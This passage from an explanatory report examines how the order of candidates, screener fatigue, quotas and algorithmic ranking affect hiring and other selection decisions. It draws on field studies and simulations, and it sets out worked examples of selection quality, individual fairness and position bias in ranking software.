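Wang and Pananjady note that researchers have found both effects in sports competitions. The Chinese essay raters described earlier seemed to show assimilation, though the same pattern could appear if a rater was temporarily more generous. Radbruch and Schiprowski think assimilation is unlikely in selection, because it arises when candidates differ little, whereas interviewers are trying to tell candidates apart.

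The gambler's fallacy is the mistaken belief that a run of one outcome makes the opposite outcome more likely, such as expecting tails after three heads. A recruiter who has approved three applicants in a row may expect the fourth to be weak before opening the file. This will hardly matter if the fourth application is clearly good or bad, but it could decide a borderline case. In a contrast effect, the recruiter compares the current application with the previous one after reading both. Both effects make approval less likely after a previous approval, so they are hard to tell apart from a log of decisions.

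Screeners may also keep a rough daily quota in mind. An interviewer who expects to recommend half of all candidates, and sees six a day, may hesitate to recommend a fourth. Psychologists call this narrow bracketing, because the interviewer treats the day's candidates as a separate group that ought to resemble the whole pool. The effect depends only on the number of earlier recommendations that day, not on their order.

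Early caution is the reluctance to give top scores while better candidates may still come. Wang and Pananjady cite a study of figure skating in which performing one place later raised a skater's percentile by 2% on average. The competitions typically had 10 or 20 skaters.

Job applications may not follow that pattern. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that applies behavioural science to policy, found that reviewers gave candidates' answers an average score of 3.35, but the answer they read first averaged 3.52. The difference was as large as the gap between the top-ranked candidate and the 12th, who was on the borderline for an interview. The first answer had an advantage on every question, perhaps because the reviewer had not yet seen a better one. Early scores also varied more. On the first question, the average deviation fell by about 17% between the first answer and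 the last.

### Interviews for scholarships and jobs

Radbruch and Schiprowski studied two organisations that interviewed candidates in close to random order and had no daily quotas. One was a German scholarship programme for first-year students who had been near the top of their school year. At its weekend workshops, each interviewer saw 12 candidates over two days and rated them from 1 to 10, with 8 or more counting as a vote to admit. The other was a large consulting company, where an interviewer typically saw three candidates in a day and decided whether to recommend hiring each one. The data cover 29,466 scholarship interviews and 8,423 job interviews.

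The researchers measured how good each candidate was from the ratings two other assessors had given the same person. Those assessors had seen different candidates beforehand, so they were not making the same comparison.

When the previous candidate was one standard deviation better on this measure of quality, the next candidate's rating was 0.09 standard deviations lower in the scholarship programme and 0.12 lower at the company. The previous candidate's quality mattered about a quarter as much as the candidate's own in the programme, and nearly half as much at the company. Candidates who followed someone with a yes were 6 percentage points less likely to get a yes in the programme, where 37% of interviews ended in a yes, and 13 points less likely at the company, where the average was 31%.

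Having three people assess every candidate didn't cancel the effect. One extra yes for a candidate's predecessors lowered the candidate's chance of a scholarship by about four percentage points, from an average of 25%. At the company, it lowered the chance of a job offer by six or seven percentage points, from an average of 29%.

The effect was probably larger at the company because its interview sequences were shorter. In the scholarship programme, a candidate who followed a yes lost about 10 points in an interviewer's second and third interviews but only 3 points in the last three. At the company, the loss fell from 15 points in the second interview to 9 in the third. As interviewers see more people, the latest one makes up less of what they compare the next candidate with. Neither experience from previous workshops or interview days nor extra interviewer training reduced the effect. In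 the scholarship programme, a gap of an hour or more roughly halved it, and a night's break almost removed it.

Contrast explains these results better than the gambler's fallacy does. The previous candidate had more influence when the two had more in common, such as their gender and field of study. At the company, a candidate's score for cognitive skills depended more on the previous candidate's cognitive skills than on that previous candidate's leadership and teamwork. The score for leadership and teamwork showed a similar pattern, but the difference could be due to chance. Two yeses in a row also had no more effect on the next decision than one did, whereas the gambler's fallacy predicts a larger effect after two.

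Interviewers also gave lower ratings when the other candidates in their sequence, including those they saw later, were better on average. They could revise their ratings at the end, so they may have been adjusting their standard to the group or aiming for a certain number of yeses. The previous candidate influenced a rating about three times as much as the average other candidate did.

The researchers preregistered their main analysis of the scholarship data, and the company's data gave similar results. This is strong evidence that the previous candidate affects how interviewers judge the next one, including in interviews for real jobs.

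### Judges, loan officers and umpires

In *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (2016), Chen, Moskowitz and Shue looked for the same pattern in three other kinds of work. The effects were largest among people who said yes about as often as no.

The first dataset contained 150,357 decisions by 357 American asylum judges, who granted 29% of requests. Courts assigned cases to judges at random, and judges heard them in the order they were filed. Judges were only 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after granting the previous request than after denying it. The difference rose to 3.3 points when the researchers excluded judges who nearly always gave the same answer to that type of applicant, and compared only similar cases heard on the same day. Nobody can say which decisions were wrong, but the researchers estimate that judges would have decided 1.6% of the cases in this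 narrower group differently if the order of cases had not affected them.

In an experiment in India, loan officers judged six real past loan applications per session, in random order, knowing that their decisions would affect only their own pay. When pay did not reward accuracy, they were 8 percentage points less likely to approve a loan after approving the previous one. Among officers with moderate approval rates, the difference was 23 points, but it fell to 5 when their pay depended on accuracy.

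Most sessions in the experiment contained four good loans and two bad ones, so the next loan really was less likely to be good after a good one (60%) than after a bad one (80%). This can't explain much of the result. The officers approved 78% of good loans and 62% of bad ones. At those rates, an unbiased officer's chance of approving a loan would have been less than one percentage point lower after an approval than after a rejection. Chen and colleagues also found similar results when they allowed for the true quality of the current loan.

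Baseball provides the clearest evidence of error. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire must judge whether the pitch passed through a defined zone, which would make it a strike, and cameras record where it went. In about 1.5 million such decisions, umpires were 0.9 percentage points less likely to call a strike on a pitch in the same place if they had called one in the previous decision. The effect was ten to fifteen times larger for borderline pitches than for obvious ones.

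Chen and colleagues favour the gambler's fallacy as the explanation. Umpires were more likely to switch their call after two identical calls than after one, and there was weaker evidence of the same pattern among asylum judges. For judges and loan officers, the quality of the previous case made no reliable difference to the next decision once the researchers controlled for the previous decision. If people were contrasting each case with the last, an outstanding case should have hurt the next one's chances more than a barely acceptable one would.

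In the interview data, Radbruch and Schiprowski found that the previous candidate's quality mattered, even after they allowed for the decision on that candidate, and that streaks didn't. Chen and colleagues found the opposite on both points. The difference may be real, since comparing two people comes naturally in an interview. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have measured the quality of the previous case too poorly to detect contrast, so the cause in their three settings is still unsettled.

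A quota doesn't explain the results for judges and umpires well. Under a quota, only the number of recent yeses should matter, not their order. But with the same number of recent yeses, judges and umpires were less likely to say yes if their latest decision had been a yes.

### MBA interviews and admissions files

The best-known evidence for daily quotas comes from *Daily Horizons* (Simonsohn and Gino, 2013), which analysed about 9,000 interviews for an MBA programme by 31 interviewers over ten years. Candidates got lower ratings when the interviewer had already rated others highly that day. According to the paper, further analyses made contrast effects an unlikely explanation.

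This study needs more caution than the others. In 2023, an investigation at Harvard concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct in other papers, which Gino denies. Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors report who collected the data for their joint papers, includes the MBA study, but its inclusion is not evidence that anything is wrong with the data. The study also had only 31 interviewers, and quota thinking would need support from an independent team even without the concern about Gino. The scholarship interviews offer some support, because ratings there also fell as the rest of the group got better, but interviewers can adjust to a strong group without having a quota.

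Reading admissions files is more like screening job applications than interviewing is. In the study of college admissions officers that Alvarez and colleagues cite, Echterhoff and colleagues (2022) found that applicants had an advantage when they followed a weaker one. They treated this as anchoring bias, the influence of an earlier value on a later judgement. Anchoring usually pulls a judgement towards the earlier value, but here the judgement moved away from it.

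Echterhoff and colleagues also proposed an algorithm that presents applications in a way that balances out the bias. Any such method needs some information about the applicants before the officer has read their files. Radbruch and Schiprowski simulated a simple version that uses only background characteristics. It starts with a random candidate, then repeatedly adds the candidate who is least like the previous one, compared with those before it. In the scholarship programme, this would have weakened the link between one vote and the next by about 40%, or about 20% if the algorithm used only the candidates' gender. These figures assume that interviewers would respond to the new order as they did to similar pairs in the old one.

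### How order can look like fatigue

Suppose a recruiter reads eight applications and never tires. The average suitability is 60. The recruiter takes one point off the current score for every four points the previous application was above that average, and adds one for every four points it was below. The contrast effect in the scholarship interviews was roughly this strong.

| Position | True suitability | Effect of previous application | Score |
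|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | none | 48 |
| 2 | 56 | +3 | 59 |
| 3 | 64 | +1 | 65 |
| 4 | 72 | −1 | 71 |
| 5 | 72 | −3 | 69 |
| 6 | 64 | −3 | 61 |
| 7 | 56 | −1 | 55 |
| 8 | 48 | +1 | 49 |

The two halves contain equally good candidates, but the average score falls from 60.75 to 58.5. With a pass mark of 70, the fourth candidate passes and the equally suitable fifth candidate fails. Anyone who knew how suitable the candidates were but saw only the average scores might conclude that the recruiter was getting tired.

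A second recruiter who read the same pile from the bottom would seem to confirm this. The application that was read third and scored 65 would now be read sixth and score 61. Both recruiters would be harsher on the candidates they read late, as if they were tiring, but the reason would be that the strongest applications are in the middle of the pile.

If the weakest applications were in the middle instead, scores would rise by 2.25 points between the halves, enough to hide a real downward drift of the same size. Over many sessions with applications in random order, these chance differences cancel out.

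The effect of a quota is harder to remove, because it persists even when the order of candidates is random every day. Suppose an interviewer sees eight candidates a day, each with a 50% chance of deserving a yes, and never gives more than four yeses. Each of the first four candidates has a 50% chance of a yes, but the eighth has only a 25% chance, because half the time the interviewer has already given four. The count restarts each morning, so the interviewer seems to recover overnight, as a tired interviewer would. To distinguish a quota from fatigue, researchers can check whether late candidates do worse only on days when the interviewer has already said yes several times.

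A high score for the first candidate can also look like the start of a decline, especially in a short session. Early caution can hide a real decline. If a recruiter is reluctant to give high scores at first and then relaxes, while also growing tired and harsher, the two changes may cancel out and leave the average score flat.

### Compared with time on task

A single previous candidate can affect a screener's judgement as much as a whole session's work can. This comparison is rough because the studies measured different things.

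| Setting | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting job interviews | After a yes v. after a no | 13 points less likely to get a yes |
| Scholarship interviews | After a yes v. after a no | 6 points less likely to get a yes |
| Asylum cases (narrower group) | After a grant v. after a denial | 3.3 points less likely to get asylum |
| Israeli parole requests, newer data | 11th in the session v. first | About 14 points less likely to get parole |
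| English breast screening | 200th woman since a break v. start of session | Recall rate of 3.2% instead of 4.7% |
| Swedish advice line | End of a shift v. start of a shift | Ratings 0.05 standard deviations more urgent, possibly by chance |

At the consulting company, following a successful candidate reduced a person's chance of success about as much as being ten places further back in the queue reduced a prisoner's chance of parole. Whom a candidate follows is usually a matter of luck and can help or harm them, whereas drift affects everyone who comes late.

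In the earlier example, a drift of one point every twenty applications added about 3 to a noise variance of 100. A contrast effect as strong as the one in the scholarship interviews would add about 6, and one as strong as that at the consulting company would add about 20.

In selection decisions, there is better evidence for the influence of the previous candidate than for an effect of time on task. The previous candidate's influence appears in real hiring decisions and in a much larger scholarship programme, and candidates came in nearly random order in both. The best evidence that people judge others more harshly as a session goes on comes from parole boards, where the order was not random. None of the field studies of time on task followed recruiters.

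It is less clear how strong contrast would be in a pile of 120 written applications. The effect faded over just 12 interviews, which suggests it would be weak for most of the pile. But the effect was also stronger when less time separated two candidates, and a recruiter who spends a minute on each application has hardly any time to forget the last one.

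## How much does drift lower the quality of the people selected?

An employer can tolerate some drift if the people selected are nearly as suitable as those who should have been. Selection quality measures this by comparing the average true suitability of the people selected with that of the best possible selection from the same pool. Employers cannot observe selection quality directly, so the estimates come from arithmetic and simulation, and they are only as accurate as their assumptions about how much screeners drift.

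### What ordinary error costs

Suppose true suitability follows a bell curve, and measure it in standard deviations from the pool's average. If a recruiter could see it perfectly and took the top 5%, the people selected would average 2.06. With imperfect scores, some candidates reach the top partly by luck, and the average falls. If the errors also follow a bell curve, the formula is:

average true suitability of those selected = 2.06 × √reliability

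Reliability is again the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between candidates. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.5, reliability is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25) = 0.80 and the average quality of the people selected is 1.84. If the error has a standard deviation of 1, reliability falls to 0.50 and the average to 1.46.

Reliability also determines how far to trust a single high score. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) uses the standard result that a candidate's expected suitability lies between the score and the pool's average, and moves closer to the average as the error in the score grows. In the earlier example, where true suitability has a standard deviation of 10 points and 5% of applicants are at 70 or above, the pool's average is about 54. With a reliability of 0.50, an applicant who scores 80 has an expected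 suitability of 67.

Even a fresh screener's errors are normally as large as the spread in quality among the applicants, judging by the reliability of the Spokane ratings of teaching applicants. Before any drift, the six applicants chosen by a perfect recruiter would average about 74 points, and the six chosen by a recruiter who makes errors of this size would average about 68.

### Harsher or more erratic

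How much drift lowers quality depends on whether the recruiter becomes harsher or more erratic, and on whether candidates must pass a fixed bar or compete for a fixed number of places. Suppose exactly 5% of candidates deserve to pass a bar, and the recruiter reads 1,000 candidates late in the session. The table compares a perfect reader with one whose random error has grown to 1 standard deviation and one who scores everybody 0.5 too low but makes no other errors.

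| Late reader | Suitable people passed (of 50) | Unsuitable people passed | Share passed | Average true suitability of those passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 50 | 0 | 5% | 2.06 |
| Erratic | 32 | 90 | 12% | 1.17 |
| Harsh | 16 | 0 | 1.6% | 2.50 |

The erratic reader passes more people than the perfect one because far more candidates are just below the bar than just above it, so random errors move more people above the bar than below it. The harsh reader passes only excellent people but turns away 34 who deserved to pass, two-thirds of the total. An employer who looked only at the quality of the interviewees would prefer the harsh reader and would not know about the good candidates who had been turned away.

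If the recruiter instead ranks the candidates and takes the top six, being equally harsh on everyone does not change who is selected, because the order stays the same. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, simulated a related case in which 100 candidates compete for ten places and the average quality of the pool shifts without the selector noticing. Ranking always captured 96% of the quality a perfect selector would have obtained. A bar fixed in advance captured between 64% and 85%, mostly because places stayed empty when the pool was weak.

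Ranking protects less against drift within a session, because only the late candidates lose points, and it doesn't protect at all against random error that grows. Emelianov and colleagues prove that when two groups are equally good but the scores for one contain more error, a selector who ranks everyone together and takes fewer than half will choose more people from the group with the larger errors. They had demographic groups in mind, but the proof also applies to the first and second halves of a pile.

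Suppose the recruiter's error is 0.5 in the first half and 1 in the second. Taking the top 5% of all scores selects about 3.1% of the early candidates and 6.9% of the late ones, so a recruiter who becomes erratic favours late candidates as a group, whereas one who becomes harsh favours early ones. The people selected have an average quality of 1.56. Taking the top 5% of each half raises the average to 1.65. Emelianov and colleagues show that taking an equal share of each group always improves quality in their model, and that the best possible selection takes a larger share of the group with the more reliable scores. Here it would take 6.9% of the early candidates and 3.1% of the late ones, for an average of 1.68.

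### A model of a tiring recruiter

Alvarez and colleagues developed the most detailed model of drift in hiring from four months of work with a European company in the Fortune Global 500. They interviewed human-resources officers, shadowed some of them and used the company's hiring software themselves. They worked most closely with five officers who screened applicants for technical jobs.

The company first built up a pool of applicants, then an officer cut the pool down on paper, and interviews and tests followed. In the paper stage, the hiring manager described the ideal candidate and set minimum requirements. For a junior data scientist, the ideal might be good English, a technical degree, certain Python skills and knowledge of European banking rules, and the minimum might be any two of the four.

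An officer often had to find 15 to 30 people in a pool of 500 within a couple of hours. At a minute each, reading all 500 would take more than eight hours, so some officers understandably stopped once they had enough. They could rely on the interviews to identify the best.

Alvarez and colleagues define a selection problem for each of these two ways of working. In best-k selection, the screener wants the k candidates with the highest total score, so must read and score everyone and then take the top k. In good-k selection, the screener wants any k candidates who reach a minimum score. The screener reads in the given order, accepts each candidate who reaches the minimum and stops after accepting k.

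Both procedures include a quota, because the company had targets for the share of women. With six places, a quota of one half reserves three for the protected group. Once candidates from outside that group have filled the other three, the good-k screener skips any others from outside the group without reading their applications.

Fatigue enters through the score:

fatigued score = truthful score + error

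The screener takes the same time over every candidate, never takes a break and doesn't notice the fatigue. It builds up by the same amount with each candidate, and the error depends on it in one of two ways. On a scale from 0 to 1, for the candidate in position t:

| Type of error | Average error | Standard deviation of error | Error for the 120th candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing random error | 0 | 0.005 × (t − 1) | 0 on average, standard deviation 0.60 |
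| Growing harshness | −0.005 × (t − 1) | 0.001 × (t − 1) | −0.60 on average, standard deviation 0.12 |

### What the simulations found

The main simulations have 120 candidates and six places, with 20% of candidates in the protected group. Alvarez and colleagues generated 10,000 random pools for each setting, using three types of pool. In one, scores centre on 0.5 and excellent candidates are rare. The other two have stronger candidates, with median scores of about 0.75 and 0.85. They divided the total true score of the people selected by the total for the best six the quota allowed, and measured how many people appeared in both selections.

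This ratio makes poor selections look better than they are. Scores are never negative, so even six candidates chosen at random would get a ratio of about 0.65 in the pool where excellent candidates are rare, and about 0.83 in the pool where they are most common.

Without fatigue, the best-k screener always finds the six best, whatever the reading order. The good-k screener does almost as well in the pool with few excellent candidates if the minimum score is high, because hardly anyone qualifies and the screener has to read most of the pile. In the richer pools, the good-k screener quickly finds six good people, but they are mostly not the six best. The best candidate may be at the bottom of the pile, which the screener never reaches. Good-k selection also comes closer to best-k when there are more places for the same number of candidates. Changing the quota doesn't affect how the two compare.

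When random error grows during screening, the best-k screener selects much weaker candidates in every type of pool, and the loss is largest where excellent candidates are rare. The good-k screener loses little quality in the richer pools, because they stop reading before the errors get large. In the pool with few excellent candidates, the good-k screener also does badly if the minimum is high, because they have to keep reading while tired to find six people.

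Stopping early can select better people than reading everyone. In the pool with few excellent candidates, the tired good-k screener selected better people than the tired best-k screener whenever the minimum score was 0.5 or more. A rough calculation without the quota shows why. The first six people to score above 0.5 have an average true score of about 0.61, because the screener is still fresh. The six people with the highest scores in the whole pile have an average true score of about 0.58, because most of those scores are high through error. The six people with the highest true scores would have averaged 0.79.

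Growing harshness did less damage to good-k selection, partly because its random component is only a fifth as large. But Alvarez and colleagues also discarded the runs in which the screener could not find six people who reached the minimum, which will often happen when a harsh screener has a high minimum. The simulations therefore leave out the main harm of harshness under a fixed minimum, which is unfilled places.

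They also tried reading orders that were related to quality. If the order and the scores have a rank correlation of −0.5, so that better candidates tend to come first, a fresh good-k screener does nearly as well as a best-k screener. At −1 the pile is perfectly sorted and both select the same six. Growing random error cancels part of this advantage where excellent candidates are rare and the minimum is high. In the richest pool, or with growing harshness, fatigue makes almost no difference once the order is related to quality. The practical suggestion is to give screeners a roughly sorted pile, although a person or an algorithm has to sort it first.

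### Where the first place in the pile is the worst

Alvarez and colleagues write that the best place in the order is the first, since that candidate meets a fresh screener. This is right if the screener grows harsher or stops early. It is wrong for a screener who reads everyone with growing random error, as a calculation with their own numbers for the pool with few excellent candidates shows (again ignoring the quota):

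| Fatigue of a screener who reads all 120 | Average true suitability of those selected, in standard deviations | Share of places that go to the first half of the pile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.06 | 50% |
| Growing random error | 0.56 | 6% |
| Growing harshness | 1.56 | 98% |

By the end of the pile, the random errors are so large that the luckiest late candidates get scores that no early candidate can match. The formula doesn't cap scores, and a candidate typically needs a fatigued score of about 1.1 to be among the top six, although a perfect candidate deserves only 1. A perfect candidate whom the screener reads first would get a place only about 10% of the time, compared with about 15% for an average candidate whom the screener reads last.

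Real score sheets have a maximum, and a recruiter would probably become suspicious if nearly all the best scores went to late candidates. The calculation still shows that "fatigue hurts late candidates" assumes a particular type of drift. It also explains why stopping early did so well in the simulations, where continuing led to a selection made up almost entirely of lucky late candidates.

### How tired is the simulated screener?

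The simulated loss is large because the simulated fatigue is extreme. How extreme it is depends on how much the candidates differ. Alvarez and colleagues describe each pool by a centre and a spread, such as 0.5 and 0.02. The medians they give fit only if the spread is a variance, although their notation suggests a standard deviation. In the richest pool, for example, the centre is 1, the spread is 0.05 and scores cannot exceed 1. They give a median of about 0.85, which matches a variance of 0.05, whereas a standard deviation of 0.05 would produce a median of 0.97.

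Under that reading, true scores in the pool with few excellent candidates have a standard deviation of about 0.14. The random error reaches that size by about the 30th candidate and is more than four times as large by the 120th. The reliability of the scores falls from 1 at the start to 0.5 after half an hour and about 0.05 after two hours. If the spread were a standard deviation instead, the assumption would be even more extreme, because the error would exceed the pool's spread by the fifth candidate.

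The growing harshness is just as strong. A perfect candidate read last would score about 0.40 on average, below the 0.50 an average candidate gets at the start.

Measured drift is far smaller than the drift in the simulation. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found that English breast-screening experts' recall rate fell from 4.66% to 3.69% over the first hundred women. If the experts' impressions follow a bell curve, that fall is equivalent to lowering every score by about 0.11 standard deviations. By the same point, the simulated screener has lowered scores by 3.5 standard deviations, about thirty times as much. The Norwegian estimates from Backmann and colleagues imply a shift of about 0.08 standard deviations between the 10th and the 100th examination. On the Swedish advice line, Andersson and colleagues estimated a shift of 0.05 over most of a working day.

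The largest drift with some support is in the newer Israeli parole data, where the grant rate falls from about 60% to 30% within a session. That fall is equivalent to lowering scores by about 0.8 standard deviations, which is less than a quarter of the drift the model assumes.

There is even less support for a large growth in random error. The Norwegian radiologists' sensitivity fell by about 1% between the 10th and the 200th examination, so their errors can hardly have grown. The spread of the Chinese essay raters' errors did not change with position either. Recruiters may be different, because a misjudged CV has no immediate consequences, and nobody has measured their errors over a session. But a recruiter whose scores were almost entirely random after two hours would have deteriorated more than any professional in the field studies.

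The model also unrealistically assumes that the screener makes no errors on the first candidate. Real screeners start with errors about as large as the pool's spread, a level the simulated screener reaches only after half an hour. The simulations therefore attribute to fatigue a lot of error that would be there anyway. Alvarez and colleagues acknowledge that others may contest their assumptions about fatigue and that different values could change the results. They present the simulations mainly as a framework into which others can put their own numbers.

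### With realistic numbers

The earlier example of the recruiter gives a better idea of how much drift is likely to lower the quality of the people selected. The recruiter's random error has a standard deviation of 10 points from the start. The recruiter reads all 120 applications in random order and selects the six applicants with the highest scores.

| Change by the end of the pile | Points lost in the average suitability of those selected |
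|---|---|
| Scores fall by 1.7 points, as in English breast screening | 0.01 |
| Scores fall by 6 points, as in the earlier example | 0.1 |
| Scores fall by 11 points, as in the newer parole data | 0.3 |
| Random error grows from 10 to 15 points | 1.9 |

By comparison, the recruiter's initial random error lowers the quality of the people selected by about six points. If the recruiter grows harsher by any plausible amount, the quality of a ranked selection falls only slightly. The growing harshness adds little to the differences that error already creates between equally good candidates, and when a late candidate narrowly loses a place, the early candidate who takes it is usually about as good.

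An increase in random error would matter much more. If random error grew by half, the quality of the people selected would fall by nearly 2 points, about six times as much as from a drift towards harshness on the scale of the parole boards. This would not show up in studies that report only average scores. In studies of pass rates it could look like leniency, because growing random error raises the pass rate when few candidates deserve to pass a fixed bar. Researchers who want to know how much drift harms an employer should therefore also measure the size of the errors.

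Under these assumptions, stopping early does not help. If the recruiter read only the first 60 applications and took the six highest scores, the people selected would be about 2.2 points less suitable than with a full read by a recruiter who did not drift. Stopping halfway would improve selection only if errors in the second half were about 50% larger than in the first. Even then, the recruiter would do better to read everyone and give less weight to late scores, because reading more does harm only when the recruiter trusts late scores as much as early ones.

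If the bar is fixed, fewer people pass as the recruiter becomes harsher. Suppose the bar is set so that 5% of applications would pass at the start, and the recruiter is 6 points harsher by the end. The pass rate falls to about 1.9%, and about four people pass overall instead of six. If the employer needs six interviewees, it will notice the shortage and can go back to the pile. If it wants everyone who is good enough, it will probably conclude that the pool was weak.

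### The same candidate at either end of the pile

Drift that hardly affects the average can still change whether a particular person is selected. Alvarez and colleagues distinguish fairness between groups from individual fairness, which requires that similar candidates receive similar treatment. If the reading order is unrelated to group membership, fatigue affects both groups equally on average, and the quota guarantees the protected group its share. The tired screener then meets the group standard but violates individual fairness, because two identical candidates at different places in the reading order face different errors. In best-k selection, a screener without fatigue treats them the same.

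They also count good-k selection without fatigue as individually fair, since the screener scores everyone consistently. This definition is narrow, because a candidate whose application is never read is treated differently from an identical one near the top, even if neither received a wrong score.

At realistic levels of drift, a candidate's chances can depend heavily on when the recruiter reads their application. If the recruiter becomes 6 points harsher over the pile, a candidate with a true suitability of 75 has about a 54% chance of being among the six highest scores when read first, and about a 31% chance when read last. That cuts the candidate's chance of an interview by more than 40%, though the drift lowers the average quality of the people selected by only a tenth of a point. With drift as small as in English breast screening, the chances would be about 46% when read first and 39%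 when read last.

An employer that cares only about the quality of its interviewees could therefore reasonably ignore drift of this size, even though candidates could have good reason to object to it.

### Can the interview repair the damage?

Interviews can correct some of a screener's errors. If the interviews reveal exactly how suitable each of the six people is, and the employer hires the best one, that person's true suitability would be about 79 with a perfect screener and about 78 with a screener whose error is 10 points. The hire would be nearly as good even though the six interviewees would be 6 points worse on average, because the employer needs only one excellent person among them and even a noisy screener usually selects one.

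Real interviews also contain errors, so an extra stage may not help. In *Dynamic screening*, Lagziel and Lehrer (2021) give an example of a team leader who interviews applicants for a technology company and accepts the top 5%. The company then adds an interview with its chief technology officer, who judges people more accurately. To keep the overall rate at 5%, the team leader now puts forward the top 10% and the officer picks half of them. The people accepted are worse on average than when the team leader chose alone.

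This happens because the team leader has to lower the bar to give the officer a choice. In the example, suitability runs from 0 to 1 and the team leader's errors never exceed 0.25. Everyone who passes the strict first version has a suitability of at least 0.78. The longer shortlist includes people with a suitability as low as 0.69, and the officer, who also makes errors, accepts some of them. The officer also ignores the team leader's scores. If the company combined the two judgments sensibly, the second interview could not make the selection worse on average.

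The result depends on errors having a maximum size, so that a high enough score guarantees a good candidate. With bell-shaped errors, no score guarantees this, and a second opinion helps more. If the first stage has an error of 0.5 standard deviations and the second an error of 0.4, the same two-stage arrangement raises the average suitability of those accepted from 1.84 to about 1.9. Lagziel and Lehrer also prove that a long enough series of stages, each rejecting only a few people, can get arbitrarily close to a perfect selection, even if no stage is more accurate than the last.

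An interview cannot help a suitable person whom the screener rejected on paper. At the company that Alvarez and colleagues studied, officers went back to the runners-up from the paper stage if no interviewee fitted the job. An officer who had read the whole pile could choose the next best, but one who had stopped early would have to start reading again.

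## What happens when an algorithm ranks the candidates first?

In most of the examples so far, the recruiter's reading order was unrelated to how good the candidates were. Many employers now use software that scores applicants and lists them from best to worst. A recruiter who works down such a list reads the highest-scoring applicants while fresh, and the rest late or not at all. Applicants whom the software underrates are therefore also the most exposed to any drift in the recruiter's judgement.

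### A strong candidate in 80th place

Suppose the software ranks the 120 applications, and its scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true suitability. One candidate has a true suitability of 75, which would normally be among the best two or three. The software ranks this candidate 80th, perhaps because the CV describes the right experience in unusual words. At that correlation, about one in 25 candidates of this quality would be ranked 80th or lower.

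With the noise in the earlier examples, a recruiter who stops after finding six people who seem to reach the bar of 70 would stop at about the 26th application in the ranking and never open the 80th. In a random order, the recruiter would read about 49 applications, and the candidate ranked 80th would have roughly a 40% chance of being among them.

A recruiter who reads the whole list reaches this candidate after about an hour and twenty minutes. If the recruiter becomes one point stricter with every twenty applications, the candidate loses about four points and has a 35% chance of scoring in the top six, compared with about 50% at the top of the list.

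The recruiter may also see the software's prediction and lean towards it. Suppose the recruiter moves every score a fifth of the way towards the prediction, which is about 51 for the candidate ranked 80th and about 66 for the one ranked first. The underrated candidate in 80th place then loses nearly five more points, while an equally good candidate in first place would lose about two.

Employers keep a human in the process partly to catch the software's mistakes. But a recruiter who reads from the top of the list is much better placed to notice an unsuitable candidate ranked too high than a suitable one ranked too low, because they read the top candidates while fresh and reach those near the bottom late or not at all.

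Ranking can still be good for the employer on average. If the recruiter reads only the top half of this list and takes the six highest scores, the people selected are about 0.4 points more suitable than if the recruiter had read all 120 in random order without drifting. The ranking adds information that the recruiter's own reading lacks, and the recruiter spends half as much time. In simulations by Alvarez and colleagues, screeners who stop early also did better with a roughly sorted pile. But the unread half contains about one in eight of the suitable candidates.

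### The people nobody reads

At large employers, the unread part of the list can be very long. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed nearly 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used pymetrics, a company whose software scored applicants on how they played online games. Each position drew 2,404 applications on average, and the software did not recommend about 42% of applicants, or roughly 1,000 people per position. Reading the other 1,400 applications at a minute each would take more than 23 hours, so even recommended applicants are not guaranteed a careful reading.

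Bommasani and colleagues treat the lack of a recommendation as a rejection, because a hiring manager with that many applications is unlikely to look further. They had no data on what the employers did. A low rank may be less likely to lead to rejection in a smaller pool. In work they cite by Fabris and colleagues, applicants in the bottom half of a ranking reached the shortlist between 18% and 31% of the time.

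Software can also repeat the same mistake about a person at several employers. An applicant screened by a tired recruiter at one firm may get a rested one at another. But some employers in the pymetrics data shared the same model, and different models often agreed. Among applicants who tried for ten positions, 4% got no recommendation for any of them, which is more than chance would produce. In a simulation, at least one model would have recommended each applicant if they had applied for everything. However, applicants would have needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent. Bommasani and colleagues could not measure how suitable the applicants were, so some of these rejections may have been correct.

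### When the software learns from clicks

Developers can train a ranking on what recruiters do, such as whom they contact, since these choices can show what recruiters want. But a recruiter may fail to contact someone either because the application was weak or because the recruiter never read it, and the software may treat both as evidence of a weak candidate.

Suppose two types of candidate are equally good, and recruiters contact 10% of the candidates of either type whose applications they read. The software happens to place candidates with conventional careers near the top, where recruiters read every application, and those with unusual careers lower down, where recruiters read one in four. Out of 1,000 candidates of each type, recruiters contact 100 with conventional careers and 25 with unusual ones. Software that learns from these contacts will rate candidates with unusual careers as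 a quarter as promising and rank them lower still. If recruiters then read only one in ten of their applications, they contact ten of these candidates, and the data seem to confirm the new ranking.

This is position bias, an advantage or disadvantage that comes only from a candidate's place in the order. The standard correction is inverse propensity weighting, where the propensity is the probability that a recruiter reads an application in a given position. The software divides each contact by that probability:

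estimated contact rate = sum of (1 ÷ probability of being read) over all contacts ÷ number of candidates

If recruiters read a position in the ranking one time in four, each contact from that position counts as four. The 25 contacts with unusual candidates then count as 100, the same as the total for the other type.

The correction is right on average but very unreliable where recruiters review almost no candidates. The table shows this for 1,000 candidates whose true contact rate is 10%.

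| Share of applications read | Expected contacts | Weight of each contact | Standard error of the corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 1 | 0.9 points |
| One in four | 25 | 4 | 2 points |
| One in 100 | 1 | 100 | 10 points |
| None | 0 | None | No estimate possible |

When recruiters read one application in 100, there is a 37% chance that they contact nobody, and the corrected rate is then zero. If they contact two people, the corrected rate is 20%. Developers often cap the weights to avoid such swings, but a cap brings back some of the original bias. If recruiters never read applications at a given position in the ranking, there are no contacts to weight, and the only remedy is to have somebody read some of those applications.

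Developers also need to know how likely recruiters are to read each candidate's file. A log of which files recruiters opened can help estimate this, but recruiters may open a file without reading it, and they may choose which files to open by the name or job title in the list. A better method is to move some candidates up or down the list at random and measure how much their contact rate changes.

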